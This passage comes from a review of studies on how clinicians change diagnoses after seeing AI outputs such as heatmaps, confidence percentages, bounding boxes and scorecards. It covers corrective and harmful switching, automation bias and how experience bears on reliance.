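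| Model right, right to wrong | 0 of 75 | 10 of 75 |
| Model wrong, right to wrong | 4 of 57 (7%) | 14 of 57 (25%) |
| Model wrong, wrong to right | 0 of 35 | 10 of 35 |
| All switches | 25 (10%) | 65 (27%) |

The corrective rate is almost four times the harmful rate in the first pattern but 1.6 times in the second. The averages are consistent with a corrective rate anywhere from 26% to 100% and a harmful rate anywhere from 8% to 68%.

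Readers' self-reports support the second pattern. In the survey, they said the feedback had changed their minds after about 20% of heatmaps and 27% of verdicts (averages of the two groups' published figures, weighted by number of answers). If 27% of readers' answers really changed, and accuracy rose by 6.4 points overall, then about 17% of all readings were corrective switches and 10% were harmful ones, which is far more harmful switching than the small net loss suggests. However, self-reports can be wrong, and this calculation compares answers about single images with answers about whole examinations.

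Some direct evidence also suggests that people abandon right answers that the model supports. McLaughlin and colleagues asked 14 radiographers to read five examinations with heatmaps from the same model, then again with the heatmaps and a checklist. The researchers had picked only examinations that the model got right. The radiographers gave 51 right answers out of 70 the first time and 47 the second, because three of them did worse. One participant complained of "errors by AI diagnosis", although all five of the model's diagnoses were right.

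Accounts of the 2021 experiment differ on what happened when the model was wrong. *How does AI feedback impact student and qualified radiographers' decision making?* (Rainey, Hughes and colleagues, 2023), a conference abstract, concluded that the model's verdict helped students and qualified radiographers in all conditions, including when it was wrong. *Artificial intelligence in radiographic image interpretation* (Rainey, 2023), a doctoral thesis from later that year, concluded that both groups followed incorrect advice. The 2025 paper reports a loss in performance when the model was wrong, but its discussion also states that the model's accuracy did not affect the increase in performance.

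The confusion may come partly from the choice of starting point. When the model's output was wrong, the raw counts show that accuracy rose slightly between the heatmap and the verdict, from 54.5% to 56.5%, but ended lower than it was before any feedback. Neither figure separates readers who resisted an error from readers who never had the right answer.

The unused whole-examination answers could largely settle whether radiographers' switches follow the model's errors. Each reader answered the same question about the same images just before and just after seeing the model's verdict. Researchers could compare each pair of answers with the verdict and the reference standard to count corrective and harmful switches directly. They could also see whether readers resisted the model's errors more often when its stated confidence was 65% than when it was 99%.

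It is unclear who can use the data. In their paper, Rainey and colleagues describe the original spreadsheets as openly available, but Ulster University lists the data as *AI in radiology C Rainey et al 2023 restricted dataset* (2023) and requires an application for access because the responses are personal.

### Does even a poor model help?

Rainey and colleagues conclude that AI can improve radiographers' accuracy even when it functions poorly. Accuracy rose by about six points, but there are several reasons to doubt that this would happen at work.

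Readers' unaided accuracy was 54.2%, below the 57.1% they would have scored by answering "no pathology" every time. They reported pathology in slightly more than half of the images from examinations without a fracture. Small screens and the wording of the question may have contributed. The question asked about pathology, but the reference standard covered only fractures.

When readers are this close to chance, even a weak model can help them. Following it every time would have given them an accuracy of 57% or 62%, depending on whether the model was right on 12 or 13 examinations. Their final accuracy was 60.6%, so there is no sign that readers and model together did much better than the model alone. This model would help reporting radiographers with proper screens less, and could lead them to change more right answers to wrong ones.

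FRACT-AI, a study of the fracture software BoneView, suggests that the gain can be small for skilled readers. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy* reports that the software had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 87.7% for abnormalities. Three reporting radiographers already had 88.2% and 89.7% without it and reached 89.2% and 91.2% with it, but neither gain was statistically significant. Three readers are too few to measure a small effect, but they had less room to improve than the participants in Rainey's survey.

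The change from single images to whole examinations may also have raised accuracy without any help from the model. Suppose a fracture is visible in two of three views, and a reader answers "yes", "yes" and "no". If each answer is scored against a standard for the whole examination, she is right on two images out of three. Asked about the whole examination, she will probably say "yes" and be completely right without having learned anything new.

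FRACT-AI shows that this effect can be large. Without AI, its 18 readers, from six professional groups, detected 82.8% of abnormal cases but only 61.8% of abnormal images. Specificity was lower for cases (82.9%) than for images (90.6%), because a false alarm in any one view can make a whole normal case look abnormal. Such a difference could account for all of the 7.6-point gain that Rainey and colleagues found on examinations with pathology. It does not explain well the 5.6-point gain on examinations without pathology, where we would expect a loss.

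The change of question could also distort the comparison between right and wrong outputs. If most of the model's errors were false alarms, it would tend to lower accuracy where the model was wrong and raise it where the model was right. Readers would then appear to follow the model even if they ignored it. If most of the errors were missed fractures, the change would hide some of the harm.

The experiment also did not include readers who looked twice without AI. The verdict always came last, after readers had seen every image at least three times, so some of the gain may come from practice with the images. In the checklist experiment, accuracy fell slightly on the second reading, which is weak evidence against a large benefit from repetition. But those readers had AI feedback both times, and the checklist may have confused them.

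The model's verdict probably helped these readers on the examinations where the model was right. The study doesn't show that a model with 57% accuracy would help radiographers in a hospital.

### Radiographers with current fracture software

A Norwegian study from 2026 comes closer to ordinary work and reports results separately for right and wrong outputs. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiographer judgment still essential in AI-assisted x-ray* describes how a team led by Kjetil Gundro Brurberg examined the use of BoneView on 1,052 emergency X-ray examinations at Bærum Hospital in January 2024. The software had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. Radiographers could override its result, and they did so in 204 cases:

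| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographer overrode it | 176 (18%) | 28 (33%) |
| Radiographer kept it | 789 (82%) | 57 (67%) |

The radiographers were 1.8 times as likely to override a wrong result as a correct one. This difference is too large to put down to chance, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they kept two out of three wrong results, and 86% of their overrides were of correct results, mainly because these were much more common.

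Nobody recorded what the radiographers thought before they saw the software's result, so these are not switch rates. Some of the 57 wrong results they kept may match mistakes they would have made anyway. Overriding the software also can't always have meant choosing the opposite diagnosis. If it had, accuracy would have fallen from 92% for the software alone to 78% for the radiographers using it, but AuntMinnieEurope reports that the radiographers with AI did better than the software. Since overrides changed the treatment pathway in almost 20% of cases, many were probably decisions about what to do with the patient.

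The number of errors is uncertain too. The article lists 77 false positives and 24 false negatives, 101 in total, but its comparison of overrides uses 85 wrong results. Even if the 28 overrides were out of 101 errors, the override rate would be 28%, still well above the 18% for correct results.

The protocol for FRACT-AI included a plan to measure whether clinicians make more mistakes when the software is wrong, but the results posted on the study registry give accuracy only by profession and seniority. *AI in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), a Danish study of hand and ankle X-rays, examined whether fracture software changed reporting radiographers' assessments when they disagreed with it. But it used the radiographers' own reports as the reference standard, which makes it hard to identify cases where the software was right and the radiographer was wrong.

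The Norwegian data also include ambiguous outputs. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* explains that BoneView labels a result positive above 90% confidence, doubtful from 50% to 90%, and negative below 50%. Of the 77 false positives at Bærum, 57% carried the "doubtful" label, which gave radiographers a warning. They had no warning for the false negatives, including a finger fracture that needed treatment. Separate override rates for positive, doubtful and negative results would show whether radiographers use the warning and whether they check less carefully when it is absent.

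## How heatmaps, percentages and other explanations change switching

A "doubtful" label warns a radiographer that the fracture software is unsure, but it doesn't show where on the X-ray the suspected fracture is. Developers add other kinds of feedback in the hope that readers will accept more good advice and reject more bad advice. Each kind answers a different question and leaves others open:

| Feedback | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
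|---|---|---|
| Verdict | What is the diagnosis? | How close the alternative was |
| Percentage | How sure is the model? | Whether the doubt comes from a poor image, a borderline case or an unfamiliar kind of patient |
| Heatmap | Where is the evidence? | What the model detected there |
| Segmentation overlay | Which features are present? | Whether they matter to the patient |
| Comparison case | What does this image resemble? | Where the resemblance lies, and where it ends |

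Readers can apply a model's output to the wrong question, as some Moorfields optometrists seem to have done when they took the overlay's colours as evidence for a different diagnosis.

Heatmaps are especially easy to misread because they mark an area without identifying what is in it. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* reports a test in lung cancer screening. The maps were made by covering parts of an image and measuring how much the model's output changed. The radiologists who labelled the marked areas all agreed on the main feature, such as a vessel or a nodule, in only 5 of 41.

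### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Twenty used Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), more than any other method. Grad-CAM starts from the same coarse grids of learned patterns as the original MURA heatmaps.

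Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of grid k at row i and column j, and let y be the model's score for "abnormal" before the final step turns it into a probability. The program first works out how much y would change if each value in the grid rose slightly. It then averages these gradients over the grid's Z cells, which gives one weight per pattern:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values set to zero:

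L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Finally, the program stretches L to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

An invented example network has a grid of four cells and two patterns. One pattern responds to sharp dark lines and has a weight of 0.5. The other responds to smooth, unbroken bone edges and has a weight of −0.25, because such edges count against an abnormality.

| Cell | Dark lines | Smooth edges | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
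|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −1.0 | 0 |

The reader sees one bright patch at the top left. In a network with the same final layers as ResNet-152, the score is the total of all the cells' weighted sums plus a constant. If the constant is −1.5, the score is 2.0 − 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, or a 38% probability of an abnormality. The model therefore outputs "no pathology" with 62% certainty. If the patient has a fracture at the top left, the heatmap marks the correct location even though the model's output is wrong.

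The reader can't see why, because the map omits both the evidence against an abnormality and the constant. Programs also usually scale each map so that its strongest cell gets the brightest colour, which makes weak evidence look strong.

A heatmap can also highlight the wrong place when the model's verdict is right. The training labels apply to a whole examination, so training doesn't penalise a network for using an irrelevant part of the image if its verdict is right. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts among the things that heatmaps can highlight. Suppose a network has learned to associate metal plates with "abnormal", and a patient has both a plate and a new fracture further along the bone. The verdict is right, but the heatmap highlights the plate. A radiographer who found the fracture but then dropped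 it because the heatmap highlighted somewhere else would be making a harmful switch.

The maps are also coarse. The last grids of ResNet-152 have 7 by 7 cells for a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, far wider than a hairline crack.

The students and radiographers in the 2021 survey may not have seen Grad-CAM maps. Rainey and colleagues call the overlay "GradCAM" in one passage, but in another they say they made the maps with Class-Enhanced Attentive Response, a technique that their co-author Devinder Kumar had published with others in 2018. Different methods can produce different maps from the same network, so the small fall in accuracy after the heatmap is evidence about the maps in that survey, and perhaps not about Grad-CAM in general.

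Those readers saw the heatmap before the model's diagnosis, so they also had to guess whether a white patch marked a fracture or just the least normal-looking part of a healthy bone.

### When a percentage should change a diagnosis

In principle, a percentage is the most useful guide to switching, because it tells the reader how much weight to give the verdict. Suppose a radiographer is 80% sure of a fracture, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the model reports no pathology. If half of such patients have fractures and the radiographer's errors are independent of the model's, the two opinions combine by multiplication:

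final odds of a fracture = reader's odds × model's odds

If the model gives a 65% probability that the arm is normal, the final odds of a fracture are 4 × 35/65, or 2.2, which is a 68% chance, so she should keep her diagnosis. If the model gives a 99.3% probability, the odds are 4 × 0.7/99.3, or 0.03, and she should drop her diagnosis.

This reasoning works only if the percentage is well calibrated. For the patient with the injured arm, a radiographer who followed the reasoning perfectly would have given up a correct diagnosis, and a careless reader who ignored the percentage might have done better.

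Readers seem to respond to displayed certainty. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2023), radiologists classified suspicious breast lesions. A heatmap alone did not improve their accuracy, but a heatmap with the model's certainty raised it by 2.8 percentage points (p = 0.045). Their willingness to change a diagnosis depended more on the certainty level than on any other factor the researchers examined.

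The heatmap probably did badly because it highlighted the border between tumour and normal tissue, while the radiologists were looking at the lesion. But this experiment included only four clinicians, according to Ud Din and colleagues, and it didn't isolate the effect of the percentage, which appeared with the heatmap.

Another experiment in the same review suggests the opposite. When 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with AI help, their accuracy was highest with the simplest display and fell as the researchers added confidence scores and then maps of the tumour's location. Rainey and colleagues' study can't resolve this conflict because it always showed the percentage with the verdict.

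### Boxes and comparison images on chest X-rays

The largest comparison of explanations with both right and wrong advice took place online between April and September 2022. It involved 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice presented as coming from an AI tool, although radiologists had prepared both the advice and the explanations. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays, chosen at random, and right for the other six.

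Some physicians saw a "local" explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a "global" one, a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. These are the numbers of right diagnoses:

| | Box on the X-ray | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Advice wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

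Some physicians received right advice and others wrong advice on the same eight X-rays, so harder cases can't explain the large gap between the rows. For a patient with a dislocated joint at the collarbone, 160 of 165 physicians given the right advice made the correct diagnosis, compared with 12 of 53 who were wrongly advised that the patient had a plaque on the lining of the lung.

These figures are not switch rates, because the physicians looked at the X-ray first but recorded a diagnosis only after seeing the advice. Since nobody worked without advice, we also can't tell how much of the gap comes from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice harming.

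When the advice was right, boxes led to significantly better accuracy than comparison images. The advantage falls from 7.5 to 3.7 points without two patients, one with a hiatus hernia (97% with boxes against 80% with comparison images) and one with a broken rib (64% against 46%). The rib result makes sense because a rib fracture is easy to overlook, and a box shows where to look in a way that a picture of another patient's fracture can't.

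When the advice was wrong, the difference in accuracy with and without boxes could easily have been due to chance. If we treat the answers as independent, accuracy could be from about 11 points lower to six points higher with boxes than without them. Boxes may therefore increase harmful switching considerably, or they may reduce it.

No group saw advice without an explanation, either. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment, partly fills this gap. It varied whether advice came with a mark on the image, and physicians were most accurate with marked advice from an AI. But all of the advice was correct, so any display that made physicians more inclined to agree would have looked beneficial.

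The 2022 experiment also tested displayed confidence. Each piece of advice came with a random percentage between 65% and 94%, which was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the advice was right, boxes beat comparison images among non-radiologists only if the percentage was 80% or more, and among radiologists only if it was below 80%. This pattern is hard to interpret. At higher percentages, the researchers also drew tighter boxes and chose more typical comparison images, so the physicians may have been responding to the pictures and not to the number.

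Physicians spent less time on advice with boxes, about 19 seconds compared with 23. The researchers combined agreement and speed into a measure of "simple trust", which was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong. They interpret this as reliance without verification. That may be correct, but a box also takes less time to inspect than a second X-ray, so the measure could be higher even if physicians checked just as carefully.

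### Optometrists and a glaucoma scorecard

Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, asked 87 optometrists whether patients with glaucoma needed to see a specialist within three months, within three to 12 months, or not currently. An answer counted as right if it matched whether and when the patient had glaucoma surgery.

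Each optometrist judged 20 patients, five in each of four formats. In one there was no AI, and in another only a recommendation. A third format added the names of the three measurements with the most influence on the recommendation, such as a thin layer of nerve fibres. The fourth showed a scorecard, which starts from a base score and adds or subtracts points for each measurement. One patient's score was

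470 − 9 − 55 − 19 − 28 − 17 = 342

and any score below 395 meant an urgent referral. An optometrist can check this sum line by line and object to a particular deduction, which no heatmap allows. The scorecard and the deep-learning model behind the other formats gave the same recommendations for all 20 patients, so only the explanations differed.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | With three measurements | With scorecard |
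|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right referrals | 51% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Agreement when the AI was right | – | 71% | 75% | 78% |

We calculated the last row from the published averages. Accuracy was significantly higher with all three AI formats than without AI, and did not differ significantly among the three. The format without AI always came first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. Copying the AI every time would have been right for 80% of patients.

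The optometrists agreed with wrong recommendations at least as often as with right ones, but they were probably somewhat better at telling them apart than this suggests. Three of the four wrong recommendations were false alarms, and optometrists working without AI exaggerated the urgency in 49% of the cases where that was possible. The optometrists who saw the recommendations might therefore have made many of the same errors unaided. The experiment can't show how many, because the recommendation was on the screen from the start.

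The standard is also debatable. A patient can need a specialist soon without ever having an operation, and an optometrist who referred that patient would be scored as wrong.

The difference between 77% and 92% is the most worrying result for explanations, and it was statistically significant (p = 0.02). It is based on one wrong recommendation per optometrist in each format, so the percentages correspond to roughly 67 and 80 optometrists. A plausible reason for the difference is that the named measurements were real findings about the patient, and a list of abnormal results may make "urgent" look better supported even if the results don't justify it.

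The scorecard explanation was the favourite of 54% of the optometrists, and only 2% preferred a recommendation without an explanation. They were fastest with the recommendation alone, taking a median of 28 seconds per patient, compared with 33 seconds with either explanation and 35 seconds without AI.

### Boxes that are part of the calculation

Grad-CAM describes a network after the fact. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, built a network whose map is a step on the way to the verdict. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The network scores overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and averages the scores to reach its verdict. During training, the researchers added a second term to the usual penalty:

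total penalty = penalty for wrong verdicts + λ Σ|patch score|

A larger λ pushes more patch scores towards zero, so the evidence ends up in a few spots. The program then draws at most 12 boxes around the strongest spots.

Six ophthalmologists read 60 photographs in each of three formats. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of right answers:

| Photographs | Unaided | Verdict and percentage | Verdict, percentage and boxes |
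|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 68 of 120 | 101 of 120 | 98 of 120 |
| Mild disease | 58 of 120 | 74 of 120 | 88 of 120 |
| Moderate disease | 94 of 120 | 98 of 120 | 97 of 120 |
| All | 220 of 360 (61%) | 273 of 360 (76%) | 283 of 360 (79%) |

Most of the improvement came with the verdict and percentage. Adding boxes led to ten more correct answers, which could be chance. That gain was all in mild disease, where the signs are tiny and a box might well help, but even there the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). The clearest benefit of the boxes was speed. The average decision took 11.7 seconds with them and 15.9 seconds without.

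The model was wrong on a quarter of the photographs by design. On these, neither form of help changed accuracy significantly, and Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the model's errors did not harm the ophthalmologists' decisions. This conclusion is too strong, because the study had only 90 such answers in each format and could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points. Three of the six ophthalmologists had also co-written the paper and marked lesions on photographs from the same collection, so they were hardly typical users.

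### Do explanations help readers catch errors?

The main argument for explanations is that clinicians know things that a model doesn't. In a later version of the glaucoma research, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, note that a model can rely on assumptions that fail in practice, and they propose explanations as a way for clinicians to check its predictions against their own experience. For this to prevent harmful switches, four things have to be true:

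1. The explanation reflects how the model reached its verdict.
2. When the verdict is wrong, something in the explanation looks wrong too.
3. Readers notice it.
4. They act on it, by keeping a right diagnosis or correcting a wrong one.

The explanations from the scorecard and the patch network are faithful to the model by construction. Grad-CAM reflects only part of the model's calculation and leaves out evidence against the class it is explaining.

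Some other methods look worse. Djoumessi and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a standard network and found that 66% of the resulting boxes contained a lesion, compared with 94% for their own patch network. On five outside collections of photographs, the figures were 0–34% and 66–97%. The standard network presumably did use lesions, since it was slightly more accurate than the patch network on the original collection, but guided backpropagation failed to show this.

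Even a faithful explanation often looks reasonable when the model's classification is wrong. Two clinicians examined 30 photographs that the patch network had wrongly classified as diseased with high confidence. The boxes typically contained real signs of diabetic damage, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis. The model had used relevant areas of the photographs but classified too little evidence as disease, much as the Moorfields overlay coloured harmless traces. This kind of mistake is harder to spot from the boxes than a model's reliance on a pen mark.

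Missed disease is harder still, because the model has no finding to mark. In the chest X-ray experiment, the wrong advice for the patient with a hiatus hernia was "normal", and only 10 of 48 physicians made the right diagnosis.

Readers may also fail to notice what an explanation does reveal. Ud Din and colleagues describe a test in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six types of explanation. They also cite an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. In the retinopathy study, the ophthalmologists decided faster with boxes than without them, even on photographs that the model got wrong. They would probably have slowed down if they had spotted a problem.

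The largest test of how explanations affect decisions found no benefit. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists right and wrong suggestions about mammograms with no, partial or extensive explanation. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. As in the chest X-ray experiment, people had designed these explanations by hand. A real model's mistakes might produce stranger heatmaps that are easier to distrust.

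One experiment in the review did record switches after an explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Of the changes prompted by the heatmap, 31% were incorrect. If the other 69% corrected errors, the 0.8-point gain corresponds to only about 18 changes in 875 readings.

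Broader reviews also report mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Only six of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

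### Would better explanations do better?

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these failures come from poor explanations, and some evidence supports them. In two studies from the review that the 13-study count comes from, explanations of incorrect advice appropriately lowered clinicians' trust in the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, although it also links over-reliance to explanations that seem very reassuring.

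The kind of explanation also seems to matter. Radiologists looking for prostate cancer on MRI rated heatmap-style explanations poorly, often because the maps marked the wrong location. In a separate study of the same task, seven clinicians used an interactive tool with explanations of its output in clinical terms, and their understanding and scoring accuracy improved.

Better localisation would clearly help when maps mark the wrong place, but it would help less when the model finds a real abnormality and gives it too much weight. So far, there is no evidence that the built-in explanations stop clinicians from following such errors. Optometrists agreed with wrong recommendations somewhat more often with the scorecard than with no explanation (85% against 77%, not significant), and the patch network's boxes made no detectable difference to accuracy on cases the network got wrong. Both tests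 included too few errors to rule out a modest benefit.

A more promising idea is to show the evidence against a verdict as well as for it. In the four-cell example, this would mean showing the −1.0 at the bottom right, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. Ud Din and colleagues report that ten clinicians who saw contrasting explanations made more accurate diagnoses and were better at judging when to trust the AI. In another experiment, showing 16 readers similar past cases raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%.

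Ud Din and colleagues take such results as a sign that comparison makes clinicians think harder. But in the chest X-ray experiment, about three-quarters of the physicians who were shown comparison images still gave a wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong. Those images illustrated only the diagnosis that the AI had suggested. Seeing a typical pneumonia beside an X-ray helps a physician find similarities to pneumonia, but it doesn't help them consider other diagnoses.

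## Whether experience and trust predict switching

Some physicians in the chest X-ray experiments rejected the same wrong advice that misled most of their colleagues. They may have been more experienced or trusted AI less. Experienced readers tend to change their diagnoses less often, but this protects patients only if the diagnoses they keep are right. Trust ratings are a poor predictor of what readers do.

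### Twelve reporting radiographers

In their 2024 study, Rainey and colleagues recruited the first three volunteers from each UK nation. All 12 radiographers read the same six examinations. Five of them also read a second set of 12, and the other seven read a different set of 12, for a total of 30 examinations. The radiographers marked any abnormality on each image, then saw the heatmap and compared it with their marks. After the last image, they saw the model's verdict and said whether the feedback would have changed their initial diagnosis.

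| | Yes, fully | Partly or maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap matched the marked abnormality | 32 | 46 | 66 |
| Agreed with the verdict | 147 | 46 | 23 |
| Would change the diagnosis | 2 | 35 | 179 |

The paper's percentages don't quite match these counts. For example, it gives the two definite switches as 1.1% of responses in one place and 0.7% in another, but 2 of 216 is 0.9%.

In most of the 179 cases where the radiographers refused to switch, they had no reason to, so most of the refusals don't show stubbornness. The radiographers fully disagreed with the model's verdict only 23 times, and 13 of those disagreements came from two examinations. If both definite switches were among the 23, the switch rate was 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 28%. That would still be low compared with a test of a newer retinal model, in which experts changed 42.6% of their diagnoses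 that differed from the model's.

The 35 "maybe" answers could change this result, but they are hard to interpret. At least 14 of the 37 "yes" and "maybe" answers must have come from radiographers who at least partly agreed with the verdict. Some of these radiographers may have been thinking about where an abnormality was rather than whether there was one.

The study can't show whether switches followed the model's errors, because the researchers had no established diagnoses for these examinations and treated the radiographers' most common answer as correct. By that standard, the model was wrong on four examinations, with three false alarms and one missed abnormality. Neither of the two definite switches was on one of these four. But if a lone radiographer had spotted a fracture that the majority missed and then changed their mind, the switch would have counted as a correction.

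The majority can't always have been large. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement among the radiographers was 0.58 and 0.41 on the two separate sets and only 0.23 on the six examinations they all read.

They found more to object to in the heatmaps. In 66 of 144 judgements on images they considered abnormal (46%), the heatmap covered none of the places they had marked. They still agreed with most of the verdicts, so they often accepted the model's answer while rejecting its apparent evidence.

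### Earlier research on experts

Rainey and colleagues suggest that the radiographers switched so rarely because they were experts, and older research supports this. In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed research on over-reliance from several fields and warned that evaluations of clinical software often overlooked the new errors it could introduce. According to Rainey and colleagues, their later experiment on prescribing, published in 2014, found that experienced users changed their minds less often, although the software improved accuracy regardless of experience.

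Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recorded how 302 people in 41 countries diagnosed skin lesions before and after AI support. The least experienced changed 26.0% of their diagnoses and the experts 14.7%. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people had answered. When the model's top suggestion contradicted them, experts changed 29.8% of the diagnoses they were confident about and 53.9% of the others. This looks sensible, because confident experts were usually right already.

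Experts were still vulnerable to bad advice. When Tschandl and colleagues altered the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis, every experience group did worse than it had without help. In *Automation bias in medicine*, Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018) analysed 9,000 readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Wrong automated diagnoses lowered accuracy by 43% among doctors training in cardiology and by 59% among those training in other fields.

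Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tried to identify the physicians most at risk of being misled by wrong advice. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays with advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both of these. The researchers called these physicians susceptible, but none of the personal characteristics they had measured predicted which physicians would be susceptible.

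The radiologists may have differed little in how susceptible they were to wrong advice, which would leave little for experience and trust to predict. About 28% of them were right on both X-rays, so on average they were wrong about half the time when the advice was wrong. If every radiologist had had the same 50% chance of error on each X-ray, about 25% would have been wrong on both and 25% right on both, which is close to the actual result. With only two X-rays per person, we can't tell whether a radiologist who was wrong on both was more susceptible or just unlucky.

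Qualified specialists also change right answers to wrong ones when AI advice is wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, 12 board-certified dermatologists classified images of moles and melanomas with and without AI support. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time (95% confidence interval 23% to 56%). In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormal chest X-rays without AI, but 21% to 33% when AI results wrongly showed no abnormality.

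### Students and qualified radiographers

The 2025 study by Rainey and colleagues compared 54 students, 23 of them in their first year, with 40 qualified radiographers. The qualified group changed their minds less often by their own account, and lost less accuracy when the model was wrong:

| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Said the heatmap changed their diagnosis | 23.5% | 14.3% |
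| Said the verdict changed their diagnosis | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Kept their diagnosis after the verdict but reconsidered it | 27.0% | 12.9% |
| Change in accuracy, model right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| Change in accuracy, model wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

The qualified radiographers avoided part of the harm from wrong verdicts and seem to have kept all the benefit of right ones. If they were simply less ready to follow advice, they should have lost some of that benefit too. Keeping it would mean they were better at choosing when to switch.

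A rough estimate from the published figures is that 57% of the students' switches were corrective, compared with 69% of the qualified radiographers' switches. This assumes that the self-reports after the verdict were accurate. Between the first and last answers, accuracy rose by 4.4 points among students and 7.5 points among qualified radiographers. On that assumption, about 19% of the students' readings were corrective switches and 14% were harmful ones, compared with 13% and 6% for the qualified radiographers.

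However, the difference in harm depends on very few answers. Where the model was wrong, the students ended with 26 right answers out of 53 and the qualified radiographers with 22 out of 39. In the raw counts, accuracy fell by 6.4 points among students and 4.1 points among qualified radiographers, and one more wrong answer from the qualified group would have made the two losses about equal. The students probably switched more often, but it's much less certain that they adopted more of the model's errors.

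The gain among qualified radiographers may also be due less to AI than it appears. It came almost entirely from examinations with pathology, on which their accuracy rose by 16.4 points while the students' fell by 3.4. On examinations without pathology, the qualified radiographers gained only 0.7 points and the students gained 10.1. Switching from questions about single images to questions about whole examinations could have helped the qualified radiographers more, even if both groups had ignored the model, because they have more practice in combining several views of an injury.

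Rainey and colleagues also grouped newly qualified radiographers with people who had more than 20 years of experience, although some of the newly qualified probably had more in common with final-year students. A finer division might have shown a larger effect of experience, but each subgroup would have had very few answers.

### More and less experienced optometrists

Carmichael and colleagues split their 30 optometrists into two equal groups by experience in medical retina clinics. The more experienced group was more confident in its diagnoses (p = 0.012) but not significantly more accurate (p = 0.244). Experience also did not significantly change how the probabilities or the overlay affected accuracy.

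The two groups also agreed with the model about equally often. The paper's p-value for this comparison, 0.080, is almost certainly a misprint, because the reported test statistic of 0.065 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.80.

The data are too thin to support Carmichael and colleagues' conclusion that wrong outputs influence all users equally. All 30 optometrists worked at a specialist eye hospital, so even the less experienced group probably knew more about retinal scans than many community optometrists. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference. The paper gives no separate counts by experience for the cases where the model was wrong, which matter most here.

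### Trainees, experts and deliberately wrong advice

The 45 ophthalmologists in the glaucoma experiment had a wider range of experience. The experts had a specialist qualification and at least five years in ophthalmology, while the trainees were still working towards the qualification. Each participant graded the photographs first alone and then with the system's advice. The researchers had told them that the system could judge glaucoma very accurately, but had designed its advice to be wrong 30% of the time.

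*Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma* gives separate results for the second round and the average improvement in each group. Together, these imply the accuracies in the first column:

| | First round, no advice | Second round, advice right | Second round, advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 45% | 67% | 42% |
| Experts | 51% | 62% | 53% |

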